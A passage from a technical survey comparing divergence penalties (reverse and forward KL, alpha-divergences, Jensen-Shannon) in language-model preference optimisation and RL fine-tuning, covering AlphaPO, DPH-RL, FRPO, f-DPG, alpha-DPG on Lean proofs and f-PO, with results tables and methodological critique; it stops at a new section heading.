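Temperature affects diversity more than the choice of penalty does. Raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 increases reverse KL's distinct-2 from 0.06 to 0.15, while switching to forward KL at 0.6 increases it only to 0.09. The extra experiments measure only diversity, so they do not show how much quality falls as variety increases.

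Wang and colleagues also studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its chance of being right. They prove that two policies' calibration errors differ by at most the average of 2√(2 KL). Since the error cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative once the KL, which is the average log ratio, reaches 0.125. In their experiments, calibration worsened during training, but it worsened less with a larger beta.

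### AlphaPO: the same curve without a reference model

Gupta and colleagues note that f-DPO showed no gain in alignment at any alpha other than 0, and they trace their own gains to a change in how the reward treats length. They start from SimPO (simple preference optimization), which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log π(y|x),

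where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. SimPO also asks the chosen response to win by a fixed margin. AlphaPO keeps the margin and replaces the logarithm:

r(x, y) = β ( 1 − π(y|x)^(−α/|y|) ) / α.

This is β times f' for the alpha-divergence, with the density ratio u replaced by π^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. At alpha = 0, the formula reduces to SimPO.

Omitting the reference model is equivalent to using a uniform one with a rescaled beta. If a reference gave every token in a vocabulary of size V the same probability, the per-token ratio would be V times the geometric mean. This would multiply all reward differences by V^(−α), which a change in beta can offset.

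Length normalisation matters more. The AlphaPO reward can also take the form

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) × ( 1 − π(y|x)^(−a) ) / a, with a = α/|y|.

When all responses have the same length, AlphaPO is f-DPO with a uniform reference and with both alpha and beta divided by that length. At 200 tokens, an AlphaPO alpha of 0.5 corresponds to an f-DPO alpha of 0.0025. The smallest nonzero alpha in the f-DPO sweep was 0.3, which is 120 times larger. This difference may explain why the two papers reached different conclusions about nonzero alpha. When lengths vary, each response has its own effective alpha, so the AlphaPO reward does not correspond to a single divergence. Its alpha therefore does not specify a point between reverse and forward KL.

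Alpha still changes how much each response in a pair contributes to the update. The slope of the reward with respect to the average log-probability is β times the geometric mean of the token probabilities raised to the power −α. At alpha = 1, a response with a geometric mean of 0.25 has twice the slope of one at 0.5. A positive alpha therefore directs more of the update to the less likely response, which is the rejected one once the policy ranks the pair correctly. A negative alpha favours the more likely response. Gupta and colleagues prove that the gradient vanishes as alpha goes to minus infinity, and they use alpha to control likelihood displacement.

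On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to instructions, AlphaPO scored about 7% to 10% higher than SimPO and 15% to 50% higher than DPO, in relative terms, with the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. On Gemma2-9B, it was only competitive. SimPO is the alpha = 0 case, so a search over alpha that includes 0 can only match or raise the best score on the benchmark used for tuning. Win rates also don't measure variety among repeated answers, so AlphaPO's gains are evidence that reward shape can raise quality, but not that it improves the tradeoff between reward and diversity.

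### Forward KL as rehearsal in DPH-RL

When a program can check answers, a practical measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Two groups have compared forward and reverse KL in this setting and got opposite results.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, favour forward KL and Jensen-Shannon. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training prompt from the base model. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct, or seven for their Qwen model. On mastered prompts, DPH-RL applies only the divergence penalty, computed on stored correct answers from the base model. On the remaining prompts, it maximises reward with no penalty.

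With forward KL, the loss on mastered prompts simply raises the log-probability of the stored answers, as supervised learning would. Li and colleagues compare this to experience replay, which mixes old examples into training to prevent forgetting.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries on the Bird dataset, then tested on Bird, on a second query dataset, Spider, and on mathematics. Two baselines, GRPO and DAPO, had no divergence penalty. GRPO scores each sampled answer relative to others for the same prompt, and DAPO is a modified GRPO. A third baseline added the usual reverse KL penalty to DAPO's settings. Greedy accuracy is the score for a single answer built from the most likely token at each step.

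| Training | Bird greedy | Bird pass@16 | Spider greedy | Spider pass@16 | Mathematics pass@k, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, alpha = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, alpha = 0.5 | 60.8 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
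| DPH-RL, alpha = 0.8 | 60.5 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon beat GRPO on every measure here, but every trained model has a lower pass@16 than the base model on both query datasets. Reverse KL and forward KL almost tie on Bird. Forward KL's advantage appears on Spider and in mathematics, so it helps more with skills outside the training data than with variety within it.

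In DPH-RL, pass@16 rises with alpha on both query datasets. The gradient suggests that this is because a higher alpha does more to recover answers that the policy has made much less likely. The upward pull on a stored answer's log-probability is −u f'(u). If the policy has made the answer 100 times less likely than the base model did (u = 0.01), the pull is 0.08 at alpha = 0.2, 0.18 at 0.5, 0.49 at 0.8 and 1 under forward KL.

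The comparison with the reverse KL baseline is harder to interpret because the baseline also handles data differently. It applies its penalty to all prompts, including hard ones, and evaluates the penalty on the policy's own samples, whether or not they are correct. It also keeps maximising reward on mastered prompts. Alpha = 0.2 is close to reverse KL, yet it scores 9.4 points higher than the baseline in mathematics, while moving from 0.2 to forward KL adds only 3.1 points. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from how the data is handled.

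Two ablations show that the penalty weight and the choice of training prompts for each loss also affect pass@16. Jensen-Shannon has a penalty weight of 0.2 in the table, compared with 0.01 for the other penalties. At 0.01, its pass@16 falls to 68.1 on Bird and 80.8 on Spider, about the same as GRPO without a penalty. When Li and colleagues applied both the reward and the Jensen-Shannon loss to every prompt, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6, above the base model, but greedy accuracy dropped to 57.4. On Bird, each of these changes moved pass@16 by more than 4 points, while switching from alpha = 0.2 to forward KL moved it by 2.5. On Spider, that switch added 5.6 points, more than the 3.3 from raising the Jensen-Shannon weight but slightly less than the 6.2 from using every prompt.

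Li and colleagues ran each method three times on the query task, but they picked the model with the highest pass@16 on Bird, which favours whichever method's scores vary most. They also measured variety more directly by training a model that could already write queries in five styles. Reverse KL left most outputs in a single style, whereas forward KL preserved several.

The result is weaker for the mathematics-trained models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, forward KL averaged 70.4 on pass@k over seven benchmarks, and reverse KL averaged 68.0. Forward KL solved five more problems across AIME24 and AIME25, which have 30 problems each. This accounts for the whole gap, because the differences on the other five benchmarks cancel out. Forward KL's average single-answer accuracy was 41.4%, the same as GRPO's and below Jensen-Shannon's 42.3%.

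### An ablation that favours reverse KL

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, reach the opposite verdict on direction. Their method, FRPO, changes how the penalty assigns blame to individual tokens. The usual GRPO penalty looks at each token separately, but an early token also affects which tokens can follow and how far they depart from the reference. FRPO therefore gives token t the weight

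A − β Σ log( π(token j) / π₀(token j) ), summed over j from t to the end of the response,

where A is the answer's normalised reward under GRPO.

Yao and colleagues add the penalty after normalising because GRPO does not maximise the plain success rate p. They show that, for rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise 2 arcsin √p instead. The slope of this function is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so a fixed β acts like β/2 on a medium prompt and about β/10 on a very hard or very easy one. The earlier ideal policies assumed the same trade-off between reward and penalty on every prompt, so they do not carry over exactly to GRPO. When Yao and colleagues put the penalty into the reward before normalising, training collapsed.

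The table compares the two directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using pass@16 and an estimator of the KL called k3.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Forward KL | 75.6 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 70.6 | 53.1 | 46.4 | 47.8 |
| Reverse KL | 84.8 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 79.2 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 52.4 |

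Reverse KL performs best on five of the six benchmarks, and on average forward KL performs worse than using no penalty. Yao and colleagues suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

The 4.6-point gap is not much larger than the effect of an implementation detail. Subtracting a rough baseline from the penalty lowered reverse KL's mean to 47.9, almost the same as forward KL's mean without a baseline. The reported standard deviations come from resampling answers, so they exclude variation between training runs.

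How the penalty is applied during training can matter more than its direction. FRPO with reverse KL raised mean pass@16 by 1.3 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10.8 points on the 30-billion-parameter model compared with the usual token-by-token penalty, but lowered it by 1.7 points on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The two groups used different models, tasks and samples.

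| | Li and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Samples for forward KL | Stored correct answers from the base model | The policy's own answers |
| Samples for reverse KL | The policy's own answers | The policy's own answers |
| Prompts with a forward KL penalty | Mastered prompts only | All prompts |
| How forward KL enters training | A separate loss that replaces the reward | A sum over later tokens, subtracted from the normalised reward |
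| Penalty weight | 0.01 for both directions | 0.01 |
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
| Main metrics | Greedy accuracy and pass@8 to pass@64 | Pass@16 |

The choice of samples is especially important for forward KL, which is an average over the reference. Yao and colleagues invert the ratio to get their simplest forward estimator, log(π₀/π), which they show is correct for samples from the reference. FRPO samples from the policy, where this quantity averages to minus the reverse KL. Subtracting it as a penalty would therefore reward the policy for leaving the reference.

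Yao and colleagues give two formulas for forward KL with the k3 estimator used in the table, and do not specify which one the ablation used. One is correct for samples from the policy. The other, u − log u − 1, is correct only for samples from the reference. Averaged over the policy's samples, it equals a chi-squared divergence minus reverse KL. Near the reference, this behaves like an alpha-divergence with alpha = −2, so reverse KL lies between it and forward KL on the alpha scale.

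The reverse KL baseline in DPH-RL raises a similar doubt. Li and colleagues say that it follows the standard GRPO implementation, which often places the reverse k3 estimator, 1/u + log u − 1, directly in the loss. The estimator has the right average value but the wrong average gradient. Over the policy's own samples, its gradient averages to

−( the average of ∇log π over samples from the reference ),

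which, by Yao and colleagues' own derivation, is the gradient of forward KL for that token. This is the accidental switch that GX-Chen and colleagues noted in GRPO. If the baseline used this estimator, Li and colleagues compared two versions of forward KL, one applied to stored correct answers and the other to tokens in the policy's own text. Their advantage for forward KL would then come from rehearsing correct answers rather than from the direction of the divergence.

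## Matching an explicit target by sampling

The comparisons of penalties did not separate the effect of KL's direction from the effect of the choice of samples. The f-DPG method separates them by fitting a policy to a fixed target under any f-divergence and always training it on its own samples, so two runs can differ only in the divergence. Go and colleagues used f-DPG to compare forward KL, reverse KL, total variation and Jensen-Shannon on thirteen tasks. Kruszewski and colleagues later used it to test the alpha-divergences on theorem proving.

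### How f-DPG works

The name comes from distributional policy gradients (DPG), an earlier method that minimises only forward KL. The extended version works as follows.

1. Define a score P(y) for every text: the base model's probability of the text, multiplied by a factor for how desirable the text is.
2. Sample a text from the current policy and compute P(y)/π(y).
3. Average P(y)/π(y) over all samples so far. This average estimates the normalising constant Z, so the target probability is p(y) = P(y)/Z.
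4. Give the sample the weight −f'(π(y)/p(y)), minus a baseline equal to the average weight of recent samples.
5. Move the policy's parameters along ∇log π(y), multiplied by the result.

The last step of the printed algorithm has +f', which would increase the divergence. The theorem behind it requires a minus sign. The baseline reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average.

The desirability factor takes one of three forms. For a pass/fail rule, it is 1 or 0. For a reward, it is exp(r(y)/β), as in RLHF. For a preference that applies to the whole distribution rather than to any single text, such as wanting half of all generated biographies to be about women, it is exp(Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y)), where each φᵢ measures a feature of the text and each λᵢ is set so that the feature has the desired average.

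The next table gives each loss's weight, shifted so that a continuous weight is zero where the policy matches the target.

| Target probability / policy probability | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | minus infinity | −0.69 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −4.6 | −0.68 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
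| 100 | 99 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Forward KL gives very large weights to texts that the policy produces too rarely. Reverse KL gives large negative weights to texts that are very unlikely under the target and infinite negative weights to forbidden texts, so it cannot handle a pass/fail target. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both extremes.

An error in Z has a limited effect. Under forward KL it multiplies every weight by the same factor, and under reverse KL it adds a constant that the baseline removes. It changes the relative weights only under Jensen-Shannon and total variation. Go and colleagues repeated one task with the exact Z and found no significant difference.

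### Sentiment, required words and bias

The first task was to make GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write positive text. The reward was the logarithm of a sentiment classifier's score, and beta was 0.1, so the target multiplies the base model's probability by the score to the tenth power. Relative to its base probability, a text with a score of 0.5 therefore gets about 1,000 times less weight than a text with a score of 1.

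The reverse KL loss reached the highest classifier scores and by far the lowest reverse KL to the target, but it did not reduce the other three divergences. Each of the other losses reduced all four, and Jensen-Shannon did best overall. The table describes the generated texts. Perplexity is lower when a separate language model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens, which suggests the text is more fluent.

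| Loss | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 |

Training with reverse KL produced more fluent but less varied text, which is consistent with a policy that covers only part of its target. The self-BLEU gap is stronger evidence than the entropy gap because its standard deviation is only 0.01. The entropies have standard deviations of 8 to 10, as large as the difference in entropy between the losses.

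The second task required the text to contain a given word. GPT-2 uses "amazing" in about 1 in 1,000 texts, "restaurant" in 6 in 10,000, "amusing" in 6 in 100,000 and "Wikileaks" in 8 in a million. These are the averages over the four words with the reward-tilted target.

| Loss | Texts with the word | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 45% | 0.66 | 90.6 |
| Total variation | 60% | 0.67 | 80.5 |
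| Jensen-Shannon | 66% | 0.67 | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 60% | 0.66 | 79.5 |

If beta was again 0.1, a policy that matched the tilted target exactly would use the four words in 96%, 93%, 57% and 15% of texts, an average of 65%. On that assumption, Jensen-Shannon's average was one percentage point above the target's, and forward KL's was 20 points below it. Reverse KL again had lower entropy, but its texts overlapped no more than the others did.

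A different loss did best on the debiasing tasks. For biographies, the target was for half to be about women and all to be about science. Reverse KL came closest, apparently with some loss of entropy, and forward KL did worst. A second task aimed to make GPT-2 write about Muslims with as much regard as about Christians. Across the losses, training raised the ratio of the two regard scores from 0.68 to 0.80 on average. Total variation did poorly here because the base model was already close to the target. Its weights stay at plus or minus 0.5 however small the remaining mismatch is, so the updates stay noisy.

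Go and colleagues also trained small models to write summaries that mention only people and places found in the source, and to write Python functions that compile. On both tasks, training converged better with Jensen-Shannon divergence than with forward KL.

### Why forward KL lost on its own measure

On the word tasks, Go and colleagues found that the model trained with forward KL ended further from the target than those trained with every other loss, even when they measured the distance by forward KL, which that training minimises. Poor tuning does not explain this, because they tuned the hyperparameters for forward KL and reused them for the other losses.

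They attribute this to noise. With a pass/fail target that accepts only texts containing "amazing", the target-to-policy ratio starts at 1,000 for accepted texts and 0 for rejected ones. A batch of 258 texts has a 23% chance of containing at least one accepted text. For "Wikileaks", the ratio for accepted texts starts at 125,000 and the chance is 0.2%.

At the first step, every usable loss gives one weight to accepted texts and another to rejected texts. With an exact baseline, these weights differ between losses only in overall size, so the rarity of accepted texts does not by itself make forward KL noisier than the other losses. Forward KL becomes noisier once the policy has moved and the accepted texts have unequal ratios. If one has a ratio of 50 and another 0.5, forward KL gives the first 100 times the weight of the second before subtracting the baseline, and a few texts with high ratios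 can dominate a batch. Jensen-Shannon gives the same two texts weights of 3.2 and −0.3.

Raising the batch size to 2,048 reduced the noise, but forward KL still did worse than the other losses. Either 2,048 samples are still too few, or noise is only part of the explanation.

Limited capacity does not explain why forward KL lags. Go and colleagues took a GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned on film reviews and trained it to match the original GPT-2. The two models have the same architecture, so the policy could represent its target exactly. Forward KL again lagged far behind and even moved the policy away from the target in total variation, while the other losses made quick progress. The policy trained with reverse KL lost much of its entropy early on, then recovered and covered the rest of the target. This is consistent with the point GX-Chen and colleagues stressed, that reverse KL need not drop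 a peak when the model can represent all of them.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that the variance of forward KL matching does not vanish as the policy approaches the target, and offers this as a possible reason why distillation on a student's own samples can beat supervised fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, each text contributes ∇log π(y), which averages to zero at the target but is not zero for any one text. f-DPG largely avoids this problem because, with a baseline of 1, its forward KL weight is p/π − 1, which is zero for every sample once the two distributions match. Forward KL's poor results in f-DPG must therefore come mainly from large values of p/π when the policy is far from the target.

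### Model size and the frontier

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Classifier scores rose steadily with size, but the losses ranked in roughly the same order, so the choice of loss still mattered in larger models. They expect this pattern to continue in still larger models. The evidence comes from one task with texts of at most 40 tokens, and 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards.

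They also plotted alignment against entropy for the sentiment task, the word tasks under both kinds of target, and the gender task. Reverse KL was at the high-alignment end and forward KL at the high-diversity end. Jensen-Shannon was on the reward-diversity frontier in every plot, and they recommend it as a reasonable default.

The frontier is a weak test because each plot has at most four models. A model drops off only if another beats it on both measures, so a loss between the two extremes has a good chance of staying on. Forward KL's high diversity could also be due to slow learning, since a policy that learns slowly stays close to the base model and keeps its entropy, whatever its loss would favour after full training.

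### alpha-DPG and the clipped weight

Kruszewski and colleagues apply f-DPG to problems with a verifier. For each problem, the target is the base model restricted to its correct answers:

p(y) = π₀(y) v(y) / Z,

where v(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Z is then the base model's success rate on the problem. The target keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

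Their method, alpha-DPG, gives each sampled answer the weight

min( (p(y)/π(y))^α − 1, 10 ),

minus the average weight of the other answers to the same problem. An incorrect answer has a weight of −1 at every alpha. At alpha = 0.001 (0.999 in the paper), almost every correct answer has a weight near 0, so training only distinguishes correct from incorrect, which is the REINFORCE limit described earlier. At alpha = 0.75 (0.25 in the paper), a correct answer has more weight the more the policy underproduces it.

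A higher alpha also gives hard problems more weight in training. At the start of training, a correct answer has a ratio of 1/Z, which is 20 for a problem that the base model solves 5% of the time and 1.25 for one that it solves 80% of the time. With an exact Z and alpha = 0.75, the gap between correct and incorrect weights is 9.5 on the hard problem and 1.2 on the easy one. At alpha = 0.001, the gap is 1.0 on both. Some of the coverage that a high alpha preserves may therefore come from more training on hard problems rather than from more varied answers to each problem.

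Without the limit of 10, training is unstable at alphas of about 0.5 and above. The limit takes effect when the ratio p/π exceeds 11 at alpha = 1, 24 at 0.75, 121 at 0.5 and about 14,600 at 0.25, so it acts mostly near forward KL. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) explains that clipping rare, very large ratios lowers the variance but introduces a bias whose size depends on an extra tunable setting. Another solution is to use a divergence that needs no clipping. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a verifier with human demonstrations, uses one whose per-sample rewards always lie between 0 and 1.

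The clipping bias in alpha-DPG means that training minimises a different f-divergence from the nominal alpha-divergence. The clipped weight never falls as p/π rises, so the corresponding generator is still convex. Its slope at u = 0 is finite, as with skewed forward KL, so the marginal penalty for dropping a correct answer is limited. The run at alpha = 1 therefore minimises a bounded variant of forward KL.

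Z is estimated from only four sampled answers per problem, and estimating it beforehand from 128 base-model answers gave no clear advantage. If the code averages over the same four answers it then weights, no ratio can exceed 4, so the limit of 10 never takes effect. The reported instability without clipping suggests the code estimates Z differently.

### Precision and coverage in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. It suits this test because one valid proof is enough to solve a problem, so a model that tries many different approaches can solve some that a more repetitive model misses.

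Kruszewski and colleagues started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 10,000 Lean problems known to be solvable and held out 200 of them for testing. Each of the 200 training steps used 128 problems, with four attempts at each problem. In testing, every model made 256 attempts at each problem. Pass@1 measured precision, and pass@256 measured coverage.

The baselines include GRPO without a KL penalty, GRPO with a strong one (beta = 0.1), and three other reinforcement-learning methods that need no value function, GPG, RLOO and ReMax. Two more baselines aim at diversity, one by giving extra credit to unlikely correct proofs and the other by optimising pass@k directly. The last column gives the entropy of the premises, which are the earlier theorems that a proof cites.

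| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 4.27 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO, credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| ReMax | 69.6 | 84.5 | 2.92 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 2.45 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 2.54 |
| alpha-DPG, alpha = 1 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
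| alpha = 0.75 | 62.1 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| alpha = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 | 3.86 |
| alpha = 0.25 | 64.8 | 86.5 | 3.68 |
| alpha = 0.1 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
| alpha = 0.05 | 68.7 | 84.5 | 3.19 |
| alpha = 0.04 | 69.7 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| alpha = 0.03 | 70.4 | 81.5 | 2.85 |
| alpha = 0.003 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 2.69 |
| alpha = 0.001 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Lowering alpha increases precision (pass@1) and reduces coverage (pass@256), but unevenly. As alpha falls from 1 to 0.1, pass@1 rises by 5.2 points and pass@256 falls by 2. From 0.1 to 0.001, pass@1 rises by another 4.7 points and pass@256 falls by another 4.5. Most of the loss in coverage therefore happens below 0.1, near reverse KL. Lowering alpha from 1 to 0.5 changes pass@1 by only a point.

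If we discard every model that another one matches or beats on both scores, four remain, all alpha-DPG models, with alphas of 0.75, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.003. The margins are small, however. One test problem is worth half a point of pass@256, and the highest pass@256, at alpha = 0.75, is four problems above the base model and two above pass@k training. The drop from 86.0 to 81.5 between alphas of 0.04 and 0.03 also looks too sharp to come from alpha alone. The broad trend is better supported, since every alpha-DPG model at 0.1 or above solved more problems than every one at 0.03 or below.

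The comparison also gave alpha-DPG more chances to reach the frontier, because Kruszewski and colleagues tried thirteen values of alpha but only two values of beta, the strength of GRPO's KL penalty: zero and 0.1. With beta at 0.1, GRPO came close to alpha-DPG at alpha = 1, within about one point of pass@1 and two test problems. Trying more values of beta between zero and 0.1 might have traced much of the same frontier.

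On the pass@k curves, GRPO without a penalty starts far ahead of the base model, but the base model overtakes it by 16 attempts. The alpha-DPG model with alpha = 0.75 overtakes the baseline that gives credit for unlikely proofs at four attempts and stays ahead.

### Which problems and proofs survive training

To explain these averages, Kruszewski and colleagues sorted the test problems by success rate. A problem is easy for a model if at least 80% of its attempts succeed, medium if 20% to 80% do, and hard if fewer than 20% do. GRPO and alpha-DPG at 0.001 turned many medium and hard problems into easy ones, but stopped solving others. Alpha-DPG at 0.75 and GRPO with a strong penalty improved on fewer problems, but only three became unsolved.

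A problem counts as "unsolved" if the model fails all 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of them, so some problems that seem lost or gained will have changed category by chance.

The diversity measures are based on counts of the premises and tactics in a model's proofs, where tactics are commands that turn a goal into simpler ones. Premise entropy was 3.87 at alpha = 0.75 and 2.60 for GRPO without a penalty, equivalent to about 48 and 13 equally common premises. Tactic entropy was 2.65 and 1.64, equivalent to about 14 and 5 equally common tactics. Across models, more diversity went with higher pass@256 and lower pass@1.

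These counts cover all 256 attempts, apparently including failed proofs. A model can therefore look more diverse simply because it fails in more ways. The base model has higher entropy than any alpha-DPG model and the lowest pass@1 of any model, so training may reduce entropy at least partly by removing errors.

A final check sampled 16 proofs from each model on a single problem. The model trained with GRPO generated the same proof all 16 times. The base model assigned high probability to all of the sampled proofs, whichever model had generated them. This suggests that training mostly changes how often the model generates proofs it could already produce.

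### How far the Lean result extends

The evidence for alpha-DPG comes from one task and one base model, as Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge. Both choices can change how training affects coverage. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once from 23 to 25 out of 30 for a Qwen model, but lowered it from 20 to 18 for a Gemma model. The training data also mattered. Of 377 programming problems, the Qwen model solved 238 before training, 240 after training on mathematics, and 228 after training on both mathematics and code. In the last case, it lost 22 of the problems it had solved before training and gained 12 others.

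Preserving diversity also means that more attempts fail verification. A single attempt fails 38% of the time at alpha = 0.75, compared with 28% at alpha = 0.001. These failures do little harm in theorem proving, because Lean rejects them. Kruszewski and colleagues warn that failures could matter more when the model is meant to follow a policy on how it should behave. Many such systems show users the first answer, with no verifier to catch a bad one.

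They also leave open the reason for alpha's effect. The divergences might have different best policies within the model's capacity, or they might only lead training along different paths. They suggest changing alpha during training to distinguish these explanations.

### A test without sampling noise

Dymetman, who co-wrote both the f-DPG and alpha-DPG papers, studied a model small enough to compute every gradient exactly. The base model generates sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The target is the base model restricted to the valid sequences, which are nine of the 27. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. Its choice of the last token cannot depend directly on the first, so it cannot represent the target.

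Dymetman trained this policy with the usual RLHF objective, which combines a reward of 1 for valid sequences with a reverse KL penalty to the base model. The target has an entropy of about 2.0.

| Beta | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Over eight random base models, the reverse-KL policy at beta = 0.02 averaged 99.6% validity, but it almost always produced the same output, and its forward KL from the target was 5.86. The bigram policy that minimises forward KL lowered it to 0.95, but its validity was only 43%. In the main run, that policy's validity was 39%, barely above the base model's 35%.

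Dymetman attributes the collapse to the reverse KL objective combined with limited capacity. That explains why the policy loses most of the nine sequences, but not why it ends with one. In a bigram policy that is always valid, the middle token must determine the last token and therefore the first, so the policy can produce at most three sequences. A policy that copies the first token twice produces three: 000, 111 and 222. If it produces them in the base model's proportions, it has a lower KL to the base model than a policy that produces only 000, and both are equally valid. It therefore scores higher at every positive beta, so the fall from three sequences to one must come from the path that training took.

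Dymetman found the same kind of failure in a model that could represent the target. Training at a small beta still collapsed, but starting from a solution for a larger beta greatly reduced the collapse. So exact gradients do not guarantee that training finds the best policy.

Dymetman did not test intermediate alphas, but a symmetric version has an exact solution. Suppose that all 27 sequences are equally likely under the base model. The divergences from the target are then

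copying policy: ( 1 − 3^(−α) ) / ( α(1−α) ),

unchanged base model: ( 1 − 3^(α−1) ) / ( α(1−α) ).

Among bigram policies, the copying policy is closest to the target for every alpha below 0.5, and the base model is closest for every alpha above it. At exactly 0.5, a range of policies between the two tie. The ideal policy therefore jumps at 0.5 from three sequences with 100% validity to all 27 with 33% validity, and above 0.5 training should ideally leave the base model unchanged. The gradual trade-off in Lean could still arise from such jumps if they happen at different alphas for different problems.

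## Matching a target from preference pairs

f-DPG and alpha-DPG draw fresh samples from the policy and need a score for each one. Many developers have only stored pairs, in which an annotator preferred one response to the other. Han and colleagues designed f-PO to fit a policy to such pairs under any f-divergence. It extends EXO, and both methods turn each pair into a small matching problem with two outcomes.

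### From a stored pair to a two-outcome target

The general version starts with K responses to one prompt, sampled from the reference model. Ji and colleagues define two distributions over these responses. The target gives each response a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. The policy's distribution gives each response a probability proportional to (π/π₀)^β, where dividing by π₀ corrects for sampling from the reference model. Both distributions are normalized over the K responses, so the method doesn't require Z(x).

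With two responses, the policy's share for the chosen one is

q = σ(g), where g = β log[ π(chosen)/π₀(chosen) ] − β log[ π(rejected)/π₀(rejected) ].

Here g is the implied reward gap from the DPO loss. The share q is 50% for every pair at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, so it is not the chance that the policy generates the chosen response.

If the rewards were known, the target share would be σ of the reward gap. A stored pair carries only a label, so Han and colleagues set the target to 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one, with ε = 0.001 in their first experiments. The f-PO loss is the f-divergence between the two:

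loss = (1 − ε) f( q/(1 − ε) ) + ε f( (1 − q)/ε ).

Every pair gets the same target, whether the annotator was certain or nearly indifferent. The loss reaches zero when q is 99.9%, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9. To reach that gap at β = 0.5, the policy would have to make the chosen response about a million times more likely, relative to the rejected one, than the reference does.

A policy can match the target of any single pair exactly, so the usual account, in which a model must choose between two peaks, does not apply there. The generator matters because training stops before the policy reaches every target, and because different pairs require conflicting changes to the policy.

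### DPO and EXO as the two ends

With f(u) = −log u, the loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log q − ε log(1 − q) + a constant.

As ε goes to zero, this approaches −log q, which is the DPO loss. The generator −log u gives the KL from the target to the policy, so DPO minimises forward KL. With f(u) = u log u, the loss is

q log( q/(1 − ε) ) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/ε ),

which is the EXO loss, a reverse KL. EXO is therefore at alpha = 0 and DPO at alpha = 1, despite the swapped names that Han and colleagues use. In the penalty placement, by contrast, f-DPO reduces to DPO at alpha = 0. Lowering alpha from 1 therefore moves f-PO away from DPO, whereas it moves f-DPO toward it.

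The two ends also respond differently to ε. DPO works with ε = 0, but EXO's loss would then be infinite. For alphas in between, ε enters the loss as ε^α. With ε = 0.001, ε^α is 0.001 at alpha = 1, 0.03 at 0.5 and 0.50 at 0.1. Even a small ε therefore has a large effect near reverse KL, and changing alpha at a fixed ε also changes the effect of the smoothing.

### One pair under three alphas

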